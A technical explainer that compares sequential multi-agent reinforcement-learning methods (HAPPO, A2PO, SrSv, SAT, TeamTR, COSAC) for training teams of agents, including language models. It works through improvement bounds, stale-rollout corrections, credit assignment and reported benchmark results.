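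The editor updates first and now restructures 60% of long drafts. This raises the value of a long draft to 6.4 and the team's expected reward to 6.25. But in the stale rollouts, short drafts still have an advantage of +0.05 and long ones −0.05. If the drafter's update raises the probability of a short draft to 60%, the expected reward falls to 6.22. That is still higher than the 6.05 at the start of the stage, as Kuba and colleagues' theorem guarantees for the ideal procedure, but the drafter's update has undone part of the editor's gain.

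Wang and colleagues base their criticism of HAPPO on an error bound. They measure an agent's change by its total variation distance, the most by which an update changes the probability of any set of actions. Let α_j be the largest such distance for agent j over all situations. For agent i, the part of the bound that a smaller step cannot reduce is

4 · max|A| · (α_1 + … + α_{i−1}) / (1 − γ)

However, a loose bound does not prove that an algorithm fails. In a one-step task, HAPPO's objective equals the exact change in reward for every agent, yet this term is positive. The drafter example shows that the failure can happen in longer tasks.

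### A2PO's correction

A2PO recalculates the advantages before each agent's update, using the same batch. Let R_t be the reward at step t, and let δ_t = R_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), which measures how much better or worse that step turned out than the value network predicted. The corrected advantage is

Â(s_t, a_t) = δ_t + Σ_{k≥1} γ^k · (c_{t+1} · … · c_{t+k}) · δ_{t+k}

where c = λ · min(1, π̂(a | s) / π(a | s)) at each later step. Here π̂ is the intermediate team, π is the team that produced the batch, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that trades bias against variance. Later surprises count for less if the intermediate team would have been less likely to act that way. The formula adapts Retrace, a single-agent method for learning from old data that Munos and colleagues published in 2016.

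In the drafter example, take λ = γ = 1. A long draft starts with δ = −0.05. If the editor restructured it, the next δ is +2, and its weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 is capped at 1. If the editor polished it, the next δ is −2, with a weight of 0.8. The two cases were equally common in the batch, so on average they add 0.2. This gives a long draft an advantage of +0.15, compared with +0.05 for a short one, so the drafter's update correctly favors long drafts.

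If the weights were not truncated at 1, the correction would be 0.4, which is exactly how much the value of a long draft has risen. Truncation halves the correction in this example, but it keeps the product of the weights from exceeding 1, however many agents and steps it covers.

Long messages would make these weights too small rather than too large. A ratio capped at 1 has an average of 1 minus the total variation distance, which is about 0.69 for the 400-token message above. After three such messages, the average weight is about a third. A reward at the end of a run would then influence an early agent mostly through the value network, which GRPO-style training lacks. Wang and colleagues tested A2PO on computer games and simulated robots, where this problem does not arise in the same form.

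### The step that gives per-agent improvement

The exact effect of agent i's update is the intermediate team's advantage, averaged over the situations and actions of the team after the update. A2PO's objective uses the old team's situations instead, and Â in place of the true advantage. The proof compares both expressions with a third, which uses the old team's situations and the intermediate team's true advantage, and bounds the two differences separately.

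The per-agent guarantee comes from the gap in situations. The intermediate team's advantage averages to zero over that team's own actions, and the updated team differs from it only in agent i. In any situation, the average advantage under the updated team is therefore at most 2 · max|A| · α_i in size, so the whole gap shrinks to zero as agent i's step does. The old team's advantage averages to zero only over the old team's actions, and the updated team differs from the old one in every agent updated so far. Using the old team's advantage instead would therefore leave an error even if agent i did not change.

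The other gap is at most ξ_i / (1 − γ), where ξ_i is the largest error in Â. Together they give

error ≤ 4γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)² · α_i · (α_1 + … + α_i) + ξ_i / (1 − γ)

An update is guaranteed to help if its gain on A2PO's objective exceeds this error. But ξ_i has no factor of α_i, so a smaller step cannot remove it. Wang and colleagues argue that ξ_i falls as the value network learns, citing Retrace's convergence proof.

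The drafter example supports this only in part. In the intermediate team, the true advantages are −0.15 for a short draft and +0.15 for a long one, while A2PO first estimates them as +0.05 and +0.15. Retraining the value network on the corrected targets changes the estimates to −0.05 and +0.05. The largest error falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and stays there, because the batch still contains the editor's old choices and truncation prevents a full reweighting. Retrace avoids this by using action values averaged over the new policy, but A2PO uses state values instead. The per-agent guarantee therefore depends on a correction that may never become exact.

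### Clipping the earlier agents' weight

A2PO also needs the compound weight W for the earlier agents' actions at the current step, and it clips this weight before use:

g = clip(W, 1 − ε/2, 1 + ε/2)

It then applies the PPO objective with r_i · g as the ratio and the usual range of 1 ± ε. With ε = 0.2, g stays between 0.9 and 1.1, so its mean square cannot exceed 1.21 for any number of agents.

Such a narrow range can discard most of the correction. In the earlier game with the distance conversion, agent 1's update produced weights of 1.4 and 0.6. The reweighted scores for agent 2 were +1.3 for choosing 1 and +0.3 for choosing 0, which correctly favoured switching to 1. With the weights clipped to 1.1 and 0.9, the scores become −0.05 for choosing 1 and +0.45 for choosing 0, so the update wrongly favours 0. Agent 1's step was larger than a clip of 0.2 is meant to allow, but the weights from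 smaller steps by several agents can multiply to the same value.

Updates to earlier agents also reduce how far later agents can usefully change. If g is 1.1, agent i gains nothing from raising the ratio of a good action above 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. A2PO therefore gives earlier agents a narrower range. The k-th of n agents gets a range of ε · (c + (1 − c) · k/n), where c is a setting between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.2, c = 0.5 and four agents, the ranges are 0.125, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.2.

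### How much tighter the bound is

Wang and colleagues compare bounds on the total error over a stage. The table shows the values of their formulas for four agents with γ = 0.99, a largest advantage of 1, and α = 0.001 for every agent. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO that updates all agents at once.

| Scheme | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| MAPPO, one batch | 1.60 |
| HAPPO, one batch | 0.45 |
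| A2PO, one batch, if the correction is exact | 0.31 |
| PPO in turn, fresh rollouts for each agent | 0.14 |

Steps of this size can raise the training objective by at most 0.8 in total, so the MAPPO bound doesn't guarantee any gain, while the other three still allow a guaranteed gain. A2PO's bound is lower than HAPPO's because each agent's error depends only on the agents updated so far, not on the whole team. An average correction error of only 0.0004 per agent would erase this difference. With α = 0.01, all four bounds are close to or above the largest possible gain.

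The experiments favour A2PO more clearly. Over nine StarCraft II maps, its average win rate was 96.9%, compared with 81.9% for HAPPO. The agents in those tests shared one set of weights, which the proofs do not cover. In simulated five-a-side football with separate weights, A2PO averaged 9.0 goals and HAPPO 2.7. A2PO also has its own rule for choosing the update order, so the correction doesn't account for the whole difference. But when Wang and colleagues added only the correction to HAPPO, its results improved significantly. A2PO still did better, and they attribute the remaining gap to clipping the joint ratio.

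### Sampling the agents in sequence instead

*SrSv* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the compound weight by having the agents act in sequence instead of updating them in sequence. A single transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, chooses the agents' actions one at a time, using the earlier agents' actions as input. It also estimates a separate value for each agent, given the earlier agents' actions and the later agents' likely actions. Averaging over all the later agents' possible actions would take a lot of computation, so the method uses their most probable actions instead.

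Training then uses a single PPO objective for all agents. Each agent's ratio compares its new and old probabilities given the same earlier actions, so the objective doesn't need a product of teammates' ratios. The shared network changes for every agent at once, so there is never a team in which only some agents have been updated. This removes the stale-batch problem within a stage, but it gives up separate weights and the guarantee that comes from updating agents in turn. It also requires agents to see their predecessors' actions during the task, as most language-model teams already do.

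Wan and colleagues object to A2PO on three grounds: finding the best order can be intractable for large teams, choosing all actions at once ignores the dependence between agents, and updating many agents in turn takes a lot of computation. The first objection has limited force because A2PO sets the order with a simple rule and does not search for the best one. The second matters for tasks in which agents could see each other's choices but do not. The third objection is valid, and Wang and colleagues themselves grouped agents into blocks when there were many. On one StarCraft II map with eight agents, however, five million steps of training took 4 hours 32 minutes with A2PO and 4 hours 23 minutes with SrSv.

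On that map, SrSv reached a 50% win rate after 1.12 million training steps, compared with 1.62 million for A2PO. SrSv's largest lead came in a driving task, where Wan and colleagues trained on 8 simulated cars and tested with up to 512. At 8 cars, 93% reached their targets with SrSv and 16% with A2PO. At 512 cars, the figures were 81% and 3%. The 512-car result is weak evidence of how A2PO scales, because A2PO already did poorly with 8. Wan and colleagues took A2PO's settings from its original paper, which did not include the driving task.

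## Improvement bounds for language models, with reused and fresh rollouts

HAPPO and A2PO adjust stale rollouts with importance weights, which become unreliable when a single action is a message of several hundred tokens. Yi Xie and colleagues proposed two schemes for language models that address this problem. SAT (sequential agent tuning), published at AAMAS 2026, collects one batch per stage and truncates the weights. TeamTR, presented at ICML 2026, collects fresh rollouts before every update. The two papers prove nearly the same lower bound on the change in reward. The bound helps explain why stale rollouts become riskier as a team grows, but at realistic settings it is too loose to guarantee an improvement.

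### KL divergence when agents take turns

In TeamTR, exactly one agent writes a message at a time, and the others take a fixed "do nothing" action. That action has probability 1 both before and after an update, so it doesn't affect the KL divergence, and the team's divergence in s equals that of the agent whose turn it is. A trainer can therefore limit the team's change without considering every combination of messages.

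SAT also allows several agents to act at once, but each update changes only one of them, so again only that agent's divergence counts toward the bound. TeamTR's result does not cover agents that write at the same time or make overlapping tool calls.

The divergence for a message is in turn a sum over its tokens:

KL(π_old ‖ π_new) = E[ KL_1 + KL_2 + … + KL_T ]

The average is over messages the old policy writes, T is the length of the message, and KL_u is the divergence between the two policies' distributions over token u, given the tokens before it. Calculating each KL_u exactly would require a sum over the whole vocabulary. TeamTR instead adds up the differences between the old and new log-probabilities of the tokens in each recorded message, then averages over messages.

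TeamTR's divergence limit of 0.01 per message is tight. In the earlier example of a 400-token message, an update shifted every 50:50 choice between two words to 52:48, which gives a divergence of 0.32. To stay within 0.01, the update could shift each choice only to about 50.35:49.65. A limit of 0.01 on the average divergence per token would be far looser and would allow a total of 4 for the same message.

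The sampled estimate is noisy, but Xie and colleagues found it fairly stable. When they recalculated it from a random half of the tokens, 2.4% of borderline updates moved to the other side of the limit.

### From one update to a whole stage

Let π̂_i be the team after the first i updates of a stage, so that π̂_0 is the team at the start and π̂_n the team at the end. The identity behind Kuba and colleagues' proof also applies to a single update:

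J(π̂_i) − J(π̂_{i−1}) = Σ_s ρ_i(s) · g_i(s)

As before, ρ_i(s) is the discounted number of visits to situation s, here by the team π̂_i. The factor g_i(s) is the average advantage of its messages there, relative to what π̂_{i−1} achieves. The available rollouts come from π̂_{i−1}, so the trainer maximises

L_i = Σ_s ρ_{i−1}(s) · g_i(s)

and the proof has to limit the error from using the wrong visits.

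Suppose that the update changes the agent's choices by a total variation distance of α per step. Compare a run of the old team with a run of the new team on the same task. By step t, the chance that the two runs have parted is at most tα, and after that they may have nothing in common. Weighting step t by γ^t and adding up the steps gives

Σ_s |ρ_i(s) − ρ_{i−1}(s)| ≤ 2γα / (1 − γ)²

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits α to √(δ_i / 2) when the KL divergence is at most δ_i. The average advantage g_i(s) cannot exceed max|A| in size. Multiplying these limits gives the penalty for the shift in visited situations. The last term covers errors in the estimated advantages:

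J(π̂_i) − J(π̂_{i−1}) ≥ L_i − √2 · γ · max|A| · √δ_i / (1 − γ)² − ζ_i / (1 − γ)

Here ζ_i is the average gap between the estimated and true advantages, over the situations π̂_{i−1} visits and the messages the updated team writes in them.

Adding the inequalities for all n agents cancels the terms for the intermediate teams on the left and leaves J(π̂_n) − J(π̂_0). The right side contains the sums of the gains L_i and of the penalties. The result holds for any update order, though the order can affect the size of the terms.

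SAT and TeamTR measure the divergence δ_i differently. SAT's theory limits it in every situation, while TeamTR limits its average over the situations that the intermediate team visits. SAT uses KL(π_new ‖ π_old), and TeamTR uses KL(π_old ‖ π_new), which is easier to estimate because the rollouts come from the old policy.

### SAT's algorithm

SAT trains a team without a coordinator or predefined roles. Each stage runs as follows:

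1. The current team produces a batch of rollouts, and the algorithm chooses an update order.
2. For the next agent in the order, it recalculates the advantages with probability ratios capped at 1, much as A2PO does.
3. It combines the advantages into one value per rollout, then standardises these values within groups of four or eight rollouts of the same task and clips extreme ones.
4. It updates the agent with a clipped objective and a penalty on the KL divergence. The probability ratio covers everything the agent wrote in the rollout, and clipping keeps it between 0.8 and 1.2.
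5. If a high quantile of the divergence across situations exceeds the limit, it backtracks and raises the penalty.
6. It moves on to the next agent with the same batch.

The algorithm departs from the theory in steps 2 and 6. In the theory, L_i is an average over situations that the intermediate team visits, with advantages estimated from that team's own rollouts. In the algorithm, every agent after the first trains on rollouts from the team as it was at the start of the stage. Xie and colleagues use ζ_i to account for the bias from capping the ratios. They describe the group standardisation as using rollouts from the intermediate team, but their algorithm never collects those rollouts.

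Capping the ratios should do little harm if the updates are small. With a limit of 0.01 on each message, the total variation distance is at most 0.07, so a ratio capped at 1 averages at least 0.93. After messages from two updated teammates, the average weight is at least 0.86.

A bigger problem is that, as with A2PO, the rollouts still contain the contexts that the old team produced, not those the updated team would produce. The bound remains true if ζ_i also includes this mismatch. But ζ_i can then grow with every earlier update, and SAT's stated penalty, which grows in proportion to n, no longer describes the full penalty.

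### Why the penalty for stale rollouts grows with n²

The TeamTR paper calculates what this mismatch can cost. With equal limits, let P be the shift penalty for one update. With fresh rollouts, each agent pays P once, for the shift that its own update causes. With stale rollouts, the third agent also pays for the shifts caused by the first two, so its penalty is 3P. In general the i-th agent pays i · P, and the totals for a stage are

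fresh: n · P  stale: (1 + 2 + … + n) · P = n(n + 1)/2 · P

The stale total therefore grows with n². The calculation is favourable to stale rollouts in one respect, because it changes only the visited situations and assumes that the advantages still suit the intermediate team. If a scheme reuses its batch without correction, its advantages are also stale, and ζ_i is larger.

These totals are worst-case limits. They assume that each earlier update shifts the contexts in the most harmful direction, so a real team with stale rollouts may lose much less, or nothing.

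### Testing the bound with numbers

With a discount factor of 0.9, advantages of at most 1 and TeamTR's radius of 0.01, the shift penalty P is 1.41 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01, or about 12.7 per agent.

| Agents | Total penalty, fresh rollouts | Total penalty, stale rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 38 |
| 3 | 38 | 76 |
| 5 | 64 | 191 |
| 8 | 102 | 458 |

If the only reward is a final score between 0 and 1, the expected reward can rise or fall by at most 1. For a stage with three agents and fresh rollouts, the bound guarantees only that the reward will not fall by more than about 38, which is true of any stage. SAT's full bound also subtracts a sampling error of about 0.8 for each of three agents, with 400 rollouts per agent and 95% confidence.

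Taking smaller steps does not help the bound certify a gain. In SAT's theory, one update can gain at most max|A| · √(2δ) / (1 − γ), or 1.41 with these numbers. The penalty is γ / (1 − γ) times this limit, so here it is nine times larger for every value of δ. With a radius δ of 0.0001, an update could gain at most 0.14 and the penalty would be 1.27. For any discount factor of 0.5 or more, the bound cannot certify a gain, even with perfect advantages. Xie and colleagues' inequality does not establish that the gain minus the costs stays nonnegative, although they describe it as certifying this.

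The weakness comes from one step in the proof. Replacing g_i(s) by max|A| ignores the fact that a small update also makes g_i(s) small, because the old policy's advantages average to zero. Wang and colleagues kept this factor in their proof for A2PO. With SAT's limit on the divergence in every situation, keeping it would reduce the penalty to

2γ · max|A| · δ / (1 − γ)²

The penalty is 1.8 at a radius of 0.01, still above the largest possible gain of 1.41. But at a radius of 0.001, the penalty would be 0.18 and the largest possible gain 0.45, so the bound could certify an improvement.

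Even the tighter bound can greatly overstate the penalty. If an agent produces only one output per run, its own update cannot change the contexts it receives. With fresh rollouts and exact advantages, the gain then equals L_i, so the true penalty is zero.

In TeamTR, Xie and colleagues call the value of the bound they track in training "a training diagnostic rather than a literal per-stage guarantee". On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, this value rose along with the measured improvement and stayed below it. Nobody can observe the true advantages, so the calculation uses a stand-in for ζ_i, and this stand-in accounts for 18% of the total penalty on average. It covers errors from clipping and standardisation, but not the error from giving every message in a rollout the same advantage, which may well be larger.

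### TeamTR's experiments

TeamTR runs the loop that SAT's theory assumes. Before each update, the intermediate team produces new rollouts, and the algorithm standardises their rewards within groups as GRPO does. It then trains one agent until the estimated divergence reaches the limit. The main experiments used three agents, which had separate weights and spoke in a fixed rotation.

To test the effect of team size, Xie and colleagues trained teams of two to eight copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, for 30 stages. The comparison scheme reused the rollouts from the start of each stage, and both schemes used the same total number of rollouts. They estimated each L_i once from stale rollouts and once from fresh ones, and added up the differences over the final stage. They also measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

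| Agents | Stale–fresh gap, reused rollouts | Stale–fresh gap, TeamTR | Accuracy, reused rollouts | Accuracy, TeamTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 75.8% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 71.2% | 86.8% |
| 6 | 1.02 | 0.11 | 66.3% | 87.2% |
| 8 | 1.89 | 0.15 | 58.7% | 87.9% |

With reused rollouts, adding agents made the team worse. With fresh rollouts, it made the team slightly better.

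Xie and colleagues report that the gap grew as n to the power 1.94 with reused rollouts and 1.07 with TeamTR, which they take as confirmation of the quadratic and linear penalties. The results for reused rollouts match the theory even more closely than the exponent suggests. The theory limits the gap to a multiple of n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs of agents. The measured gap is between 0.067 and 0.08 per pair at every team size, which is surprisingly regular for a worst-case limit. The exponent of 1.94 is harder to reproduce, since a standard power-law fit to the published averages gives about 2.3.

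With the same limit on each update, the theory allows the gap to grow with n² whether rollouts are reused or fresh, so it does not explain why the gap grew only linearly under TeamTR. The gap measures how far the intermediate team's contexts have moved from those at the start of the stage, and collecting fresh rollouts does not stop the team from moving.

A second set of experiments removed or changed parts of TeamTR. Each team had three Qwen3-8B models and was tested on AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

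| Version | Accuracy on AIME24 |
|---|---|
| Full TeamTR, radius 0.01 | 88.1% |
| KL penalty without a strict limit | 84.9% |
| Radius 0.001 | 82.5% |
| Fresh rollouts only every two updates | 79.3% |
| Radius 0.1 | 75.1% |
| Reused rollouts with importance weights | 74.5% |
| Reused rollouts without importance weights | 71.1% |
| No trust region | 68.3% |

Removing the trust region lowered the score even more than reusing the rollouts did. Fresh data reflects how an agent's current teammates behave, but it does not stop the agent from taking too large a step. Collecting fresh rollouts half as often lowered the score by 8.8 points, about half the drop from reusing rollouts throughout. The smaller differences are less certain, because one AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 points and each version had only three training runs.

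Importance weights recovered only 3.4 of the 17 points. The weights for whole rollouts were very uneven, so after one teammate's update, a weighted batch was equivalent to a fresh batch 42% of its size. After two updates, the figure was 18%, and for the last agent in a five-agent team, it was 4%.

These weights are hard to reconcile with a divergence limit of 0.01 per message. After a single update, 2.1% of the weights exceeded 10, which implies a divergence of at least 0.14 per rollout. An agent that stayed within the limit would have to write at least 14 messages per rollout to reach that divergence. TeamTR's AIME24 rollouts averaged only about 3,200 tokens, including prompts, so some updates probably far exceeded the limit.

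Fresh rollouts also worked better with larger models and with tools. A team of 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models scored 92.5% on AIME24 with TeamTR and 77.8% with reused rollouts. On τ-bench, where agents use tools to handle customer requests, the average first-attempt success rate rose from 45.6% to 52.9%.

Comparisons with other kinds of training are less informative. A single Qwen3-8B model trained with GRPO scored 39.1% on AIME24, but it received only one agent's share of the training budget. The paper also reports no accuracy for a team whose agents all update at the same time.

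### How fresh rollouts can cost only 11% more

On AIME24, Xie and colleagues found that collecting a new batch for each of three agents took 11% more rollouts than reusing them, although it might be expected to take three times as many. Over 40 stages, TeamTR used 49,200 rollouts and the scheme that reused them used 44,300. The number of tokens rose by the same proportion, and the time per update rose from 172 to 193 seconds.

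Smaller batches appear to explain this. In the team-size experiment, the researchers kept the total number of rollouts per stage equal by giving each TeamTR update fewer of them. The rollout counts suggest that they did much the same on AIME24. With three updates in each of 40 stages, TeamTR had about 410 rollouts per update, while the other scheme had about 1,110 per stage and could use all of them for every agent. Giving each TeamTR update 1,110 rollouts would have required about 133,000 in total, three times as many as the other scheme used.

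Each TeamTR agent therefore trained on about 37% as much data per update, which makes the random error in its estimates about 1.6 times as large. The accuracy results suggest that a smaller batch from the current team was more useful than a larger one from an outdated team. However, the 11% figure does not mean that a trainer can add fresh rollouts and keep the same batch size with little overhead.

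### SAT's results

SAT's main results are hard to interpret because the text and the table are inconsistent about which team achieved them. Xie and colleagues trained one team of three Qwen3-4B models and another of three Llama 3.1-8B models.

| Scores | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH-500 | Team according to the table | Team according to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher set | 86.3% | 76.7% | 99.1% | Qwen3, 3 × 4B | Llama 3.1, 3 × 8B |
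| Lower set | 70.3% | 63.4% | 86.1% | Llama 3.1, 3 × 8B | Qwen3, 3 × 4B |

The disagreement matters because the paper's headline claim, that three 4-billion-parameter models outperform Qwen3-32B, holds only if the table is right. Qwen3-32B scored 81.4% on AIME24 and 72.9% on AIME25.

The paper's other experiments support the text. In the replacement experiments, the Qwen3-4B team starts from an average score of 56.5 on AIME24, AIME25 and a set of detective puzzles. This is exactly the average of the lower set of scores, while the higher set averages 69.4. In another experiment, a team with two Qwen3-4B models and one Qwen3-8B scored 72.1% on AIME24, so it would be odd for three Qwen3-4B models to reach 86.3%. The published proceedings contain the same contradiction.

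The comparison with OpenAI's models also has a labelling problem. The SAT paper lists nine benchmark scores for o3-mini, and the TeamTR paper lists the same nine scores for o4-mini, so at least one label must be wrong.

In practice, SAT did not improve the reward at every step. Xie and colleagues report violations of steady improvement in the first stage at rates between 2.5% and 4.7% for the original team and the teams with replaced agents. They do not compare SAT with a version that collects fresh rollouts, so their results do not show whether SAT's correction for stale data is sufficient.

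### Replacing an agent in a trained team

When agents have separate weights, one agent can be replaced with a newer model while the rest of the team is kept. Both papers present this as an advantage of their schemes. The theoretical support is modest. The bound applies to updates from any starting team, including one with a new member, but not to the replacement itself, which the TeamTR paper acknowledges can lower the reward.

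To soften the change, both schemes first bring the new model close to the old one. SAT's theory does this by mixing the two policies:

π_mixed(a | s) ∝ π_new model(a | s)^w · π_old agent(a | s)^(1−w)

The weight w is the largest value that keeps the KL divergence from the old agent within the limit. TeamTR instead trains the new model to imitate the old agent's messages on 500 contexts from the team's rollouts, until the divergence falls below the limit. When the old agent is weaker, the new model loses much of its strength at first by imitating it closely, and later training has to restore that strength.

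Xie and colleagues tested TeamTR's method on a team of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After 20 stages, they replaced the smallest with Qwen3-8B and trained for another 20. They added one adjustment at a time:

| Preparation (each row adds to the one above) | Immediate drop on AIME24 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 points | 58.2% |
| Same system prompt for all agents | 12.1 points | 67.5% |
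| Separate reasoning blocks turned off | 8.7 points | 73.1% |
| Common format for tool calls | 6.2 points | 76.8% |
| Imitation of the old agent | 2.9 points | 85.3% |

Most of the benefit came from simple changes that made the models' formats compatible, which reduced the initial drop by 12.1 points and raised final accuracy by 18.6 points. Imitation reduced the drop by another 3.3 points and raised final accuracy by another 8.5. Retraining the whole team from scratch did worse than using the fully prepared replacement with the same remaining budget.

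In SAT's replacement experiments, swapping two of the team's three Qwen3-4B models for Qwen3-8B raised the average score from 56.5 to 66.9. Training the same combination from scratch gave 66.5, so nearly all of the gain came from the larger models, and the main benefit of replacement was avoiding a restart. The paper's text gives averages 1.3 points lower than its table, but the gains are the same.

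Replacing one Qwen3-4B with Gemma-3-12B raised the average by 3.2 points, but replacing it with Llama 3.1-8B lowered the average by 0.6, although the Llama model has twice as many parameters as the Qwen model. The table lists a KL limit of 0.010 for both replacements. However, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models divide text into different tokens, so a token-level divergence between them is not defined. TeamTR restricts its method to models with the same tokens and leaves other replacements to future work.

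## Updating agents in the order in which they speak

TeamTR keeps its data current by running the whole team again before every update. In a pipeline, where each model reads what the earlier models wrote, part of an old rollout may still be accurate. Suppose a planner, a coder and a reviewer speak in that order, and the trainer updates the planner first. The recorded plans no longer show what the planner would write, but the recorded programs and reviews still show how the coder and reviewer respond to such plans. If the trainer had started with the reviewer instead, only the reviews would be out of date.

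Call the task and all the messages before an agent's turn its prefix, and the messages after its turn the continuation. If the agents have separate weights, the update order determines which of the two goes out of date:

| Update order | Prefixes in the old batch | Continuations in the old batch |
|---|---|---|
| First to last (the speaking order) | outdated | current |
| Last to first | current | outdated |

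### Credit for a message, given its prefix

COSAC, the method that Deshmukh and colleagues developed in part at Adobe Research, updates agents in the speaking order. An earlier version of the paper called it CAPO. It gives agent k the credit

A_k = E[ R | a_1, …, a_k ] − E[ R | a_1, …, a_{k−1} ]

where a_1, …, a_k are the messages of the first k agents on a given task. The credit is the expected reward just after the agent's message minus the expected reward just before it. This is the ordinary advantage, with the prefix as the situation.

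Once the prefix is fixed, the first expectation depends only on the agents after k, and the second only on agent k and the agents after it. If agents update in speaking order, none of these agents has changed since the team produced the batch when agent k's turn to update comes. The old rollouts therefore give the right credit for a message after a recorded prefix, without importance weights.

In a small example, a planner writes a detailed or a short plan with equal probability, and a coder then writes a careful or a quick program. The coder is careful 80% of the time after a detailed plan and 30% of the time after a short one.

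| | Careful program | Quick program | Average, given the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Short plan | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.42 |

The team's expected reward is 0.57. Suppose the planner writes a detailed plan, which raises the expected reward to 0.72, and the coder then writes a quick program, which earns 0.4. The planner's credit is 0.72 − 0.57 = +0.15, and the coder's is 0.4 − 0.72 = −0.32. These sum to −0.17, the difference between the actual reward and the original expected reward. MA-GRPO, a multi-agent form of GRPO that gives every agent the same advantage, would assign −0.17 to both, discouraging a good plan.

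Subtracting any number that depends only on the prefix leaves the comparison between an agent's possible messages unchanged. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that subtracting the expected reward given the prefix, b*, minimizes the mean square of the agent's signal, averaged over the later agents' replies. Subtracting another number b instead raises this mean square by exactly the average of (b − b*)². They call the signal that uses b* the sequential aristocrat utility, after a similar quantity that David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed in 2001 for agents that act at the same time.

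### The prefixes are still the old ones

COSAC trains the coder on the old planner's plans without correcting how often each prefix appears. HA-GRPO's importance weights would make that correction, but Deshmukh and colleagues accept the outdated prefixes to avoid the noise those weights add.

The old proportions do little harm if the coder can learn a separate response to each kind of plan, because the best program for a given plan doesn't depend on how common the plan is. But one set of weights has to serve all plans, which was also the weak point of the mirror-learning guarantee. Suppose an update makes the coder follow every plan more literally, which raises the reward by 0.2 after a complete plan and lowers it by 0.1 after a sketchy one. If 90% of the old plans were complete, the average gain in the batch is 0.17. If only 10% of the new planner's plans are complete, the update lowers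 the average reward by 0.07, even though every credit in the batch is correct. A planner that takes small steps would change its plans much less than this in one stage.

Plans that the old planner never wrote are a harder problem because the batch contains no examples of them. The coder can't learn to handle them with COSAC or any set of importance weights.

### How COSAC estimates the credit

The coder's exact credit in the example requires knowing that a detailed plan leads to an average reward of 0.72. A batch seldom contains enough runs with the same prefix to measure such averages directly, so COSAC fits a simple model of the reward:

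R ≈ φ_1(a_1) + φ_2(a_2) + … + φ_K(a_K)

Each agent's message adds its own amount to the reward, whatever the other agents write. COSAC chooses these amounts by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ_n ( R_n − Σ_k φ_k(a_k in rollout n) )² + λ · Σ φ²

The second term penalises large values, which keeps the fit stable when some messages are rare. Long messages almost never repeat exactly, so the method first sorts messages into groups and then fits one amount per group.

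The planner and coder example fits this model exactly. A detailed plan adds 0.1 and a short one 0, while a careful program adds 0.7 and a quick one 0.3. Under the model, the earlier agents' amounts appear in both expectations and cancel, so an agent's credit has only two parts:

- The direct effect is the amount for the agent's own message minus its average amount after this prefix. For the detailed plan, this is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05.
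- The downstream effect is the change in the later agents' expected amounts. The coder's expected amount is 0.62 after a detailed plan and 0.52 on average over both plans, a difference of 0.10.

They add up to the planner's credit of 0.15. Two thirds of that comes from the detailed plan's influence on the coder, which a method that measured only the direct effect would miss.

To estimate the downstream effect, COSAC returns to each recorded prefix and has the later agents write several new continuations. It scores them with the fitted model, so they require no further unit tests or human ratings. Estimating the expected reward before agent k's message also requires continuations, in which agent k itself writes a new message. COSAC reuses the ones it drew for agent k − 1, which started from the same prefix. This reuse depends on updating the agents in speaking order, so that agent k and the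 agents after it have not changed since those continuations were drawn.

The continuations still require generating extra text. With four agents and four continuations at each point, a rollout of 4 messages needs 24 extra messages. This is worthwhile when rewards are expensive, for example when people provide them, but less so when they come from a few quick unit tests.

The fitted model replaces the noise of importance weights with two other kinds of error. If the reward depends on combinations of messages, the credit is biased, and the bound on this bias grows with the size of the misfit and with how strongly later agents react to the current one. The credit also has random error, whose variance is at most

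2(1 + m) · R_max² / (λ + Nκ) + 4m²B² / L

Here m is the number of later agents, N the number of rollouts and L the number of continuations. B limits the fitted amounts, and κ measures how well the batch covers the groups of messages. The bound grows with m², whereas the variance of HA-GRPO can grow exponentially with the number of agents already updated. Strictly, the bound applies only to a version of the algorithm that draws new continuations for both expectations, while the algorithm itself reuses them.

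### Tests with simulated agents

Deshmukh and colleagues first tested COSAC on a one-step task in which each agent in a line chooses one of four actions after seeing the previous agent's choice. They varied the team size, how much the reward depended on pairs of actions, and how strongly each agent tended to copy the one before it. The table shows regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward over all of training, averaged across 15 combinations of settings with 300 runs of each.

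| Agents | COSAC | MA-GRPO | HA-GRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.142 | 0.255 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.119 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| 8 | 0.103 | 0.119 | 0.218 | 0.267 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.125 | 0.253 | 0.273 |

With two agents, MA-GRPO's shared advantage worked best. With ten, COSAC's regret was 18% lower than MA-GRPO's. HA-GRPO's regret was twice MA-GRPO's, so correcting the prefixes with importance weights was much worse than leaving them uncorrected, even though the weights were capped.

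C3 tries alternative actions and obtains a real reward for each resulting run. All methods had the same total number of real runs, so with ten agents C3 completed 25 training iterations and the others completed 300. C3's results mainly show the effect of using so many runs per iteration under this budget.

COSAC improved on MA-GRPO much more in its estimates of credit than in its regret. With sixteen agents and a fully additive reward, the mean squared error of its estimates was about 30 times smaller than MA-GRPO's. MA-GRPO's signal is noisy but correct on average, and many small updates can cancel out much of the noise.

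The full version of COSAC clearly outperformed a version without the downstream effect only when each agent almost always copied the previous one at the start of training. The main comparison did not include such strong copying. When agents had no tendency to copy, the version without the downstream effect did as well or slightly better. The training experiments estimated the agents' contributions by averaging over sampled continuations instead of by ridge regression, so they test a variant of the method.

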